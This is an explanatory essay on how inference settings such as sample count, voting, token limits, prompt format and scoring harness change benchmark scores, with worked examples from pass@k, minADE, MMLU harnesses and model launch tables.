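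The software used to resize images is another hidden setting in FID, along with the number of images. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues in which different resizing software gave very different scores.

### The nearest of six paths

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby cars and pedestrians will go. A driver approaching a junction may turn left or carry straight on, and a model that averages the two predicts a path into the kerb. Many forecasting models therefore output several candidate paths. The usual score, minADE, counts only the candidate nearest to what the driver actually did:

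minADE_K = min over k of (1/T) Σ_t ‖y_t − x_{k,t}‖

Here y_t is the true position at time t, x_{k,t} is the position on candidate path k, and T is the number of time steps. A related score, minFDE, uses only the final position.

Suppose a model predicts six paths with average errors of 0.8, 1.5, 2.2, 3.0, 4.1 and 6.4 metres. Its minADE with K = 6 is 0.8 metres. If the model is most confident in the third path, its minADE with K = 1 is 2.2 metres. A planner in a moving car can't identify the path with the lowest error, because the errors can only be calculated afterwards.

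*Context-Aware Timewise VAEs for Real-Time Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2023) lists each model's error with one predicted path and with the best of five. On nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, the average error of one version of the Trajectron++ model fell from 4.08 metres with one path to 2.41 metres with the best of five. The models in that table differ by less than a quarter of a metre at either setting, so the number of paths affects the error far more than the choice of model does.

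Forecasting researchers mostly handled sample counts well, because their benchmarks fixed K, the number of candidate paths. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) notes that the main datasets limit how many candidates an entrant may submit. *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024) reports K = 1 and K = 6, as is common practice. It also uses a version of minFDE that adds (1 − π)² to the error, where π is the probability the model gave to its best path. If that path ends one metre from the true endpoint, it scores 1.01 when π is 0.9 and 1.64 when π is 0.2.

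Papers that use the same K can still select the path by different rules. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) follows the Argoverse benchmark, which takes the path with the nearest endpoint and averages the error along it. The formula above, from *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026), takes the path with the lowest average error. Both results are called minADE, but for the same predictions, the formula's result is never higher than Argoverse's.

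A deeper objection to best-of-K scoring is that it rewards hedging. Only the nearest path counts, so a model does better by spreading its guesses more widely than the real probabilities justify. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* cites critics who say the score pushes models towards the square root of the true probability density. If drivers are nine times as likely to end up in one place as in another, the best-scoring model would put only three times as many guesses there.

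Readers also cannot always convert a score from one K to another. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* points out that many forecasting models produce a fixed set of K paths by design. Testing them at a different K would therefore mean retraining them.

### Pass@k

Programs are easier to score than paths because a computer can run them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, on a set of 164 programming problems called HumanEval. Each problem came with unit tests, small checks that a correct program passes. The paper reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests.

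Drawing k programs for each problem and checking whether any passes gives a noisy measure of pass@k, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their case) for each problem and used all of them in the estimate.

Suppose c of the n programs are correct. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from the n, where C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!). A choice contains no correct program only if all k come from the n − c wrong ones, and there are C(n − c, k) ways to do that. The share of choices with at least one correct program is therefore

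pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over all problems. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repeats of the experiment. Any k of the n programs are k independent tries, so each choice of k succeeds with exactly the probability the tester wants to know. Averaging over all the choices keeps that expected value and removes much of the noise.

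With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five programs, and in C(7, 5) = 21 of them all five programs are wrong. The estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%.

Estimating the success rate as 3/10 and using the formula for five independent tries gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83.2%. This is lower than the unbiased estimate, which assumes five different programs are drawn from the ten, because independent tries can draw the same wrong program twice.

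It may seem odd to prefer 91.7%, since 83.2% would be exactly right if the model's true success rate were 30%. But the tester doesn't know the true rate, and a model with a rate of 30% won't always get three out of ten. Over many repeats, it would produce these results:

| Correct programs out of 10 | How often | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 41.0% | 50.0% |
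| 2 | 23.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | about 99% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **76.0%** | **83.2%** |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because getting too few correct programs by chance lowers it more than getting too many raises it. Dropping from three correct programs to one lowers it by 42 points, while rising from three to five adds only 14. The bias shrinks as n grows.

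The unbiased formula makes scores with different n comparable on average, but a smaller n still gives a noisier score. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, another code model, used n = 200 for openly available models and n = 20 for those available only through a company's service. Sampling error is about three times as large with 20 programs as with 200.

The best temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures make each program a little worse on average but make the programs more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed. A tester who uses one temperature for every k will understate some of the scores.

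"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) gives results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs for each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed the unit tests, it solved 77.5%. A user without those tests has to choose a program in some other way. Choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 tries depended on having the tests.

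In APPS, a harder set of programming problems, each problem statement includes three worked examples of inputs and outputs, which a user can run as tests. Chen and colleagues had Codex write 1,000 programs per problem and discarded those that failed these examples. On the easiest group of problems, one program picked from those that passed was correct 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% without filtering. The method is legitimate because anyone with the problem statement could do the same. But the paper calls the 22.8% "filtered pass@1", and a reader who overlooks the word "filtered" could take it for the result of a single try instead of 1,000.

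### Voting on the answer

A solution to a mathematics problem usually can't be checked by running it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed self-consistency, a method that samples several solutions, each with its own written reasoning, and takes a majority vote over their final answers. In practice the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, so it may have less than half.

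On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The gain is large enough to reverse a comparison between models:

| Model | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

GPT-3 leads by 3.6 points in both columns. Comparing PaLM's score with voting to GPT-3's score from a single answer would put PaLM 14 points ahead. Companies later published launch charts with this kind of mismatch.

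Wang and colleagues took care to match the number of samples when they compared voting with other methods. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, they compared it with beam search for a smaller model, UL2:

| Beam width or sample count | Beam search | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 19.3% | 24.9% |
| 10 | 16.1% | 25.3% |

With one sample there is nothing to vote on, and random sampling does worse than greedy decoding, so voting needs several samples to make up the loss. Wider beams made this model worse, much as they did in translation. Wang and colleagues suggest that beam search produces outputs too similar to each other for voting to help. They also found that accuracy usually levelled off quickly, so 5 or 10 samples gave most of the benefit of 40.

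Voting works when correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. With 100 samples, the right answer will almost always have the most votes, even though most of the samples are wrong.

If there are only two possible answers, all the mistakes fall on the same one. A model that is right 30% of the time then gets a majority of five right only when three, four or five of its samples are right:

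10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16.3%

The chance that at least one of the five is right is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83.2%. So the same model on the same question scores 30%, 83% or 16%, depending on how the tester counts. The table gives the three scores for other success rates on a two-answer question:

| Right on one try | Any of five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83.2% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50.0% |
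| 60% | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 94.2% |

Random guessing between two answers, shown in the 50% row, scores 96.9% on the any-of-five measure. Pass@k is therefore not very informative for multiple-choice tests when k is large.

Any-of-k suits tasks where something other than the answer key can identify the successes, such as a company's own test suite or a proof checker. The same condition applies when an agent makes several attempts in parallel. Majority voting suits problems that have no checker, as long as the answers are short enough to match against each other. Pass@1 describes how most people use a chatbot, asking a question once and reading the reply. Averaging pass@1 over several runs of a benchmark makes it less noisy but doesn't raise its expected value, whereas voting can.

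### When the ranking reverses as k grows

In results that Chen and colleagues published in 2021, a product from the company Tabnine beat the smallest Codex model by 2.6% to 2.0% when each had one try per problem, but lost by 7.6% to 8.6% when it was enough for at least one of 100 tries to succeed. The test had 164 problems, so one percentage point is fewer than two problems, and this reversal may have been chance. In 2025 a similar reversal became the main evidence in a dispute about whether a popular form of training teaches models anything new.

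In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of output more likely. This clearly raises pass@1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models, using the same temperature, prompts and length limit for both. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

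An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 questions, the base model has a 30% chance of answering each of 90 correctly and no chance on the other 10. After training, it has an 80% chance on each of 75 questions and no chance on the other 25.

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| 16 | 89.7% | 75.0% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but with many tries it solves fewer of the questions than the base model. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones. They also found that, with enough tries, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved on AIME24, a set of competition problems.

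One objection is that a model given hundreds of tries may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, and the trained model led on this measure at every k they tested, up to 1,024.

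Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the base model's successful answers to 25 of the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved. For 24 of them, they found at least one answer with correct reasoning. They also found the reversal in programming, where it is hard to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain all of the reversal, although 25 questions is a small sample, and Wen and colleagues' result depends on how well their judge model evaluates mathematics.

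Other researchers found direct examples of new ability. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 tries each, but solved all of them after training in stages. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in 256 tries became solvable, while others that it had solved no longer were. Pass@256 falls when such losses outnumber the gains, so a fall doesn't rule out gains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

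All of this work assumed that the reversals were real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether they were statistically sound. Pass@k scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't show that two curves cross. Yang required evidence, across the whole curve at once, that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per reply. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine.

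The limit on reply length turned out to matter a great deal. Yang compared one trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems:

| Token limit | Base replies cut off | Trained replies cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | visible, but may be chance |
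| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | statistically supported |

The base model writes longer replies, so a short limit cuts off more of them before they reach an answer. More than half of the trained model's 19-point lead at 8,000 tokens disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, the trained models instead had more of their replies cut off and fell behind at every k.

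Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed real reversals, leading by 7.6 and 11.4 points at k = 1 but trailing by about 2 points at k = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no supported loss.

The losses came from a small group of problems, 2% to 3% of those the base model could solve, where training had made the model settle on one wrong answer. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

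The reversal is real for some small models, but it is much smaller than the gain with a single sample, and an unreported token limit can create or hide it. Failing Yang's test doesn't prove that a model has no reversal, since many of the comparisons had too few problems to detect a small one. Adding problems helps more than adding samples per problem. For the 16,000-token comparison, Yang estimated that 4,000 problems with 128 samples each would detect the reversal 88% of the time, while 1,000 problems with 512 samples each, the same total, would detect it only 49% of the time.

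### Comparing models at the same budget

A fair comparison of models that produce many outputs needs the same number of samples (k) and the same selection rule for each model, and the rule must not use the answer key. Pass@k and minADE do use it, so they measure what a model could produce, and nobody should compare them with the score of an answer chosen without the key. Testers also need to report the total computation, including discarded samples and any model that ranks them, because models with the same k can still use different amounts of computation if one writes replies three times as long.

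*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (Helcig and Jaggi, 2026) reports a comparison that meets these conditions. It uses LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts with a blank reply and fills it in over a fixed number of steps. The method fills in ten replies to the same question in parallel. Before a reply takes a word in some position, the software lowers that word's score according to how many of the other replies already have it there. This makes the replies more varied, and a majority vote picks the answer.

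The natural baseline is ordinary majority voting, in which the model generates the ten replies independently. Both methods used the same voting rule and ten replies of 128 steps each, or 1,280 runs of the model per question. On GSM8K, the new method scored 2.06 points higher when the model filled in its replies in blocks of 32 tokens, and 14.50 points higher when it could fill in any part of the reply at any time.

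Their results also show how much an unmatched comparison would have overstated the new method's gain. A version of the method with no randomness scored 80.38%, against 70.17% for a single greedy reply, a gain of 10.21 points with ten times the computation. Ordinary voting over ten replies scored 77.05%, so about two-thirds of that gain came from having ten replies to vote on and the other 3.33 points from the new method.

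## Checklists and shared test software, 2017 to 2024

A reader can check that two models had the same budget only if the testers reported it. To address missing information, conferences from 2017 onwards asked authors to disclose more, and programmers wrote shared test software that fixes many settings for everyone who uses it. The push for disclosure began with worries about training, which helps explain why the early checklists had little on inference.

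### Five seeds against five

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for instance by making a simulated robot run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). If the two groups had been presented as different algorithms, one could have appeared to be better.

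There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will always produce groups whose results look very different. The experiment therefore shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do. Samples that small were normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had their own paper.

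The choice of software mattered at least as much. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of the algorithm TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. Three versions of another algorithm, DDPG, averaged 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. Papers rarely described the details that differed between versions.

These seeds and programs affected how the models learned, so they aren't inference settings. But the work directly influenced benchmark reporting, because Joelle Pineau, who co-wrote it, later led work on the best-known checklist.

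### The best of n training runs

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the size of a network. They usually try many combinations of settings, keep the one that does best on validation data (examples set aside for such choices) and report only that one. A team that tries more combinations tends to find a better one, even if its method is no better.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the score that a team should expect for each possible number of trials, n. The estimate needs no extra experiments. If the trials are independent, the best of n scores at most v only when all n of them do, and the chance of that is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all of them score below v leaves the chance that the best is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

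E[best of n] = Σ_v v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over all the scores observed, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of completed trials that scored v or less.

Suppose a team ran five trials and got 60, 62, 64, 66 and 70. The middle column below gives the formula's results for these invented scores:

| Trials allowed | Formula from *Show Your Work* | Average over sets of different trials |
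|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| 3 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 70.0 |

The formula in effect draws trials with replacement, so it can count the same poor trial twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. Chen and colleagues avoided the same problem with pass@k. If every trial scores either 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the plug-in estimate of pass@k, which is too low on average.

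*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators by how often each ranked the worse model higher. The two biased estimators made the fewest mistakes. An estimator that is slightly low for both models but varies less between experiments can be better for comparing them, though not for reporting the score itself.

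Dodge and colleagues used their 2019 method to show that which model performs better can depend on the budget. They gave two text classifiers 50 trials each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and a neural network had the higher expected accuracy after that. Giving both the same number of trials didn't equalize their budgets, because one trial took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, on different hardware.

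In another test, they compared three ways of representing words for a classifier of film reviews. With less than two hours of computing, an older set of fixed word representations did best. With roughly six hours to a day, the best choice was ELMo, a pre-trained language model, left unchanged. With ten days, training ELMo further worked better. An earlier paper had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged, but that was the best choice only in the middle range of computing time.

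Dodge and colleagues drew a practical rule from this. If the model with the smaller tuning budget wins, the result stands, because more tuning could only have helped it. If the model with the larger budget wins, either the model or the budget may be the reason. The rule also applies to inference, except that extra computation there can lower a score, as wide beams did in translation. A model that wins with one answer against a rival's vote over 32 answers is therefore probably better, but not certainly.

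They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing, against a list of ten details they thought papers should report. None reported all ten. While 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, 30% released code and only 10% stated how many combinations they had tried.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, made a reproducibility checklist compulsory for submissions in 2019. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, reprint it in full. Authors had to indicate whether their paper included, among other things:

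- the exact number of evaluation runs
- a description of how they ran the experiments
- all the hyperparameters they used to generate the results
- clearly defined error bars
- a description of the computing hardware

None of the checklist's items mentions temperature, beam width, sample count or prompts. A careful author could read "all the hyperparameters" as including them, but an author thinking only of training could tick every box without reporting them.

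In the same year, the conference introduced a code policy under which it expected, but did not require, code to be released with accepted papers on new algorithms. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4%. ICML, a rival conference, reached 67% in 2019 by only encouraging code release, so the checklist probably explains only part of the increase. Authors' answers were also not fully reliable, as reviewers confirmed the code for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it.

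Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. For 36% of submissions, authors answered that error bars did not apply to their results, although for 87% they said they had clearly defined their measures. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged having no conclusive evidence that any of this had improved the papers.

Later evidence is somewhat better. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a similar checklist at language-processing conferences. Authors reported more about hyperparameters, summary statistics and computing requirements after the checklist was introduced. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted, though this may only mean that careful researchers write better papers. Just 46% of submissions claimed to release their code.

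More recently, authors have often treated the checklist as a formality. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 answers from the checklists that EMNLP published for its accepted 2025 papers. The checklist covers package versions, parameter settings, and whether a result comes from a single run, an average or a maximum. Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why. In the conference's main track, 44.9% of the explanations that Jinnath and Zhao assessed were empty or no longer than ten words.

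Word count is a crude measure, since "we used a single run because of cost" is a good explanation in eight words. But 6% of the checklists also contained contradictory answers, and some "yes" answers cited a section that did not address the question. The items on experiments had the fewest weak explanations.

The current rules are stricter, at least as written. NeurIPS (2026) rejects any submission that lacks a checklist, without reviewing it. Authors must state whether they have disclosed everything needed to reproduce the main results, to the extent that it affects the paper's main claims. This applies whether or not they release code. The wording covers any inference setting that could change a conclusion, but authors judge which settings those are.

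The answer "N/A" can also mean "Not Available", so an author who has lost the settings can give the same answer as one who ran no experiments. For closed models, NeurIPS accepts limited access as long as other researchers have some way to check the result. It also collects a separate report on computing resources, but tells authors in its handbook that reviewers will not use the report.

Even a perfectly honest checklist does nothing to make two papers' settings match. That was the job of shared software.

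### One question, three scoring rules

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard ran its tests with lm-evaluation-harness, free software from the research group EleutherAI. One test was MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects. Users noticed that the MMLU score of Meta's LLaMA model was far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper.

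Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the test software. Meta had adapted the code released by MMLU's creators, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's version. Stanford's HELM test suite had a third. All three showed the model five worked examples before each question, and their prompts differed only slightly. For example, EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options.

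The scoring rules differed more. One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the right answer is A. Suppose that a model's most probable next word is "Glucose", at 40%, and that the rest of its probability falls on the four letters. The options below are real but the probabilities are invented:

| Option | Letter | Text, given the letter | Letter and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
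| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 25% | 2% | 0.50% |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| C. via hexokinase | 12% | 6% | 0.72% |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 8% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

The original code compares only the four letters. A has the highest probability, so the model gets the point.

HELM lets the model write its answer. The model writes "Glucose", which is not one of the letters, and gets nothing.

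The January 2023 version of EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text. C has the highest probability, partly because it is short, so the model is again marked wrong. The software could also divide the logarithm of each probability by the answer's length in tokens, much like length normalisation in beam search. If A has nine tokens and C has five, A would then score higher than C, and the model would be marked right.

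Hugging Face ran all three versions on eight models:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
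| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Scores from the original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, probably because the five worked examples teach most models to answer with a letter. EleutherAI's version scored LLaMA-65B almost 15 points lower than the original code did and Falcon-7B almost 10 points higher, so adding a constant could not convert one set of scores into the other. It also ranked Falcon-40B first, 3.9 points ahead of LLaMA-65B, while the original code had it 7.8 points behind.

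Hugging Face considered choosing the version that gave the highest average score, since that would bring out the most ability in the models. It thought the original code did this, although HELM's average over these eight models is slightly higher (42.6% against 42.3%). It also worried that the original code's rule helps weak models too much by allowing only the four letters as replies. The rule also requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models don't always reveal.

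Contributors to EleutherAI's software changed its MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. "MMLU on lm-evaluation-harness" therefore refers to two different tests, depending on the version. Hugging Face identified the exact version of each program it had compared, which anyone repeating the comparison would need to know.

### What the shared software fixes

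EleutherAI's software includes a default configuration for each benchmark, which specifies the prompt and scoring method. A user can change the prompt by editing one line, then share the configuration file and the software version. Together these record which prompt was used, much as SacreBLEU's signature recorded how text was split into words.

Someone still has to choose the software's default settings. Biderman and colleagues, who develop it, first look for a procedure that the people who train models widely agree on. If there isn't one, they use a clear official version, then whatever people who evaluate models agree on, and finally their own preference among the common versions. They put trainers first partly because many trainers don't release their models, so others can compare with a published score only by copying the procedure behind it. This is sensible, but it lets the companies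 whose models are being tested set much of the standard.

HELM puts more weight on letting outsiders inspect the results. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that uses one simple set of prompts for every model and publishes a score for each of the 57 subjects, along with the full text of every prompt and prediction. A reader who doubts a score can look up the questions the model got wrong and see whether it lacked the knowledge or only answered in the wrong format.

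OLMES, a written standard from the Allen Institute for AI (2024), fixes five worked examples for each benchmark. Testers score every model twice, once by the letters of the answer options and once by their text, and use the better result. Two models may therefore have different scoring rules, but the reason is stated and applies equally to both.

Developers can also tailor their models to a shared default. Biderman and colleagues describe some who trained their models to suit the leaderboard's format, down to the characters that separated parts of the prompt. Shared software also prevents mismatches only among people who use the same harness, since different harnesses have different defaults, as the four versions of GPQA-Diamond did.

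### Small changes to the prompt

In a 2023 paper, Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of formatting alone by keeping the content of each prompt the same and varying details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between fields. The largest gap between the best and worst formats on a task was 76 percentage points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, but typical gaps were much smaller. They also found that how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, which is a bigger problem for comparisons.

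Biderman and colleagues tested a larger change on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by comparing two formats. In the cloze format, the prompt doesn't list the answer options, and the software compares the probabilities of each answer's text. In the MMLU-style format, the prompt lists lettered options, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters.

| Model | Cloze | MMLU-style |
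|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |

The lettered format raises the scores of the two strongest models by more than 20 points and lowers those of the two weakest to the level of guessing. The margins of error are under three points. On an easier set of ARC questions, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% with the cloze format and 26.5% with the lettered format. Biderman and colleagues, whose group trained that model, write that if the lettered format had been the convention at the time, they might have wrongly blamed the training data and spent months trying to fix it.

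They think the developers of Mistral and LLaMA used lettered options for their published ARC scores, because those scores match only the results obtained with that format. As far as they know, the companies' reports never mentioned the format.

These models date from 2022 and 2023, and most of them were not trained to follow instructions. Newer models are probably less sensitive to changes in wording, as Epoch AI's results on GPQA-Diamond suggest. But the scoring method can still make a large difference, as it did for Gemma-4 in the audit by Berriche and colleagues.

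Biderman and colleagues mainly advise testers to release their exact evaluation code. Publishing the prompts is necessary but not enough, because benchmarks also have quirks that their users seldom write down. For example, MMLU's official score is an average over all questions. Averaging the 57 subject scores instead can change the result by several points, because the subjects have different numbers of questions. When testers can't release code, Biderman and colleagues want them to report the generation settings, the answer-extraction rules, and how much they tuned the prompts and on which models. They also ask authors to describe the set-up in one place, so that readers don't have to trace it through earlier papers.

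### Do rankings survive?

A reader who only wants to know which model is better may not care about any of this, as long as changing the settings leaves the models in the same order.

There is good evidence that model rankings often hold even when scores change. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old photographs carried over to the new ones. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, author of a new book on benchmarks (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026), considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He has also studied why they drove progress anyway. Part of the explanation may be that rankings hold up better than scores.

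The language-model results support the argument more than their authors suggest. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt affects rankings, but in their ARC table only the bottom two models change places, and they are 0.7 points apart in the column where the order flips, well within the margin of error. A similar change of format on MMLU left all five models in the same order. Hugging Face's test compared eight models, which gives 28 pairs. The original code and HELM ranked 26 of those pairs in the same order, and the original code and EleutherAI's old version did so for 23.

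The argument does not hold for closely matched models. On the original code, three of the five pairs that EleutherAI's version reversed were less than three points apart. But in the other two, Falcon-40B overtook LLaMA-65B from 7.8 points behind, and Falcon-7B overtook LLaMA-7B from 9.7 points behind. All five pairs included a Falcon model, so the scoring rule probably suited that family. A ten-point lead over another developer's model may therefore be less secure than a five-point lead over a smaller version of the same model.

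Gaps between the best models have also become harder to detect on the older tests. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reported that models had reached the human baseline on three of the leaderboard's tests, MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Hugging Face moved the leaderboard to harder tests in June 2024 and has since archived it, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

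The argument also assumes that every model took the test under the same settings. Recht and colleagues changed the photographs for all their models at once, but published comparisons often mix settings, which can change the ranking. Mixtral beats Mistral by 6.6 points on ARC when both are tested in the cloze format and by 8.9 when both are given lettered options. A table that used Mixtral's cloze score and Mistral's lettered-option score would put Mistral 15.7 points ahead.

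## Unmatched settings in company announcements, 2023 to 2026

When a company launches a language model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of rival models. The company runs its own model but often copies the rivals' scores from their developers or from public rankings. The result can easily be a table like the imaginary one that put Mistral ahead of Mixtral.

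Critics complain about three faults in these tables. Some companies print mismatched settings next to the scores, which a reader can correct for if matched results exist somewhere. Others disclose a setting only in a footnote, so most people who see the score never learn of it. Others leave the setting out, so a reader can only guess at it.

### Gemini Ultra and Grok 3

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Small labels under the scores marked Gemini's as "CoT@32" and GPT-4's as "5-shot". GPT-4 saw five worked examples and answered each question once. Gemini wrote 32 solutions to each question. Google then used a variant of majority voting, taking the most common answer if enough solutions agreed and the model's greedy answer otherwise.

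Google's technical report gave results for both models under each method, including its own runs of GPT-4 with voting:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Majority vote over 32 samples | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Google's variant of the vote | 90.0% | 87.3% |

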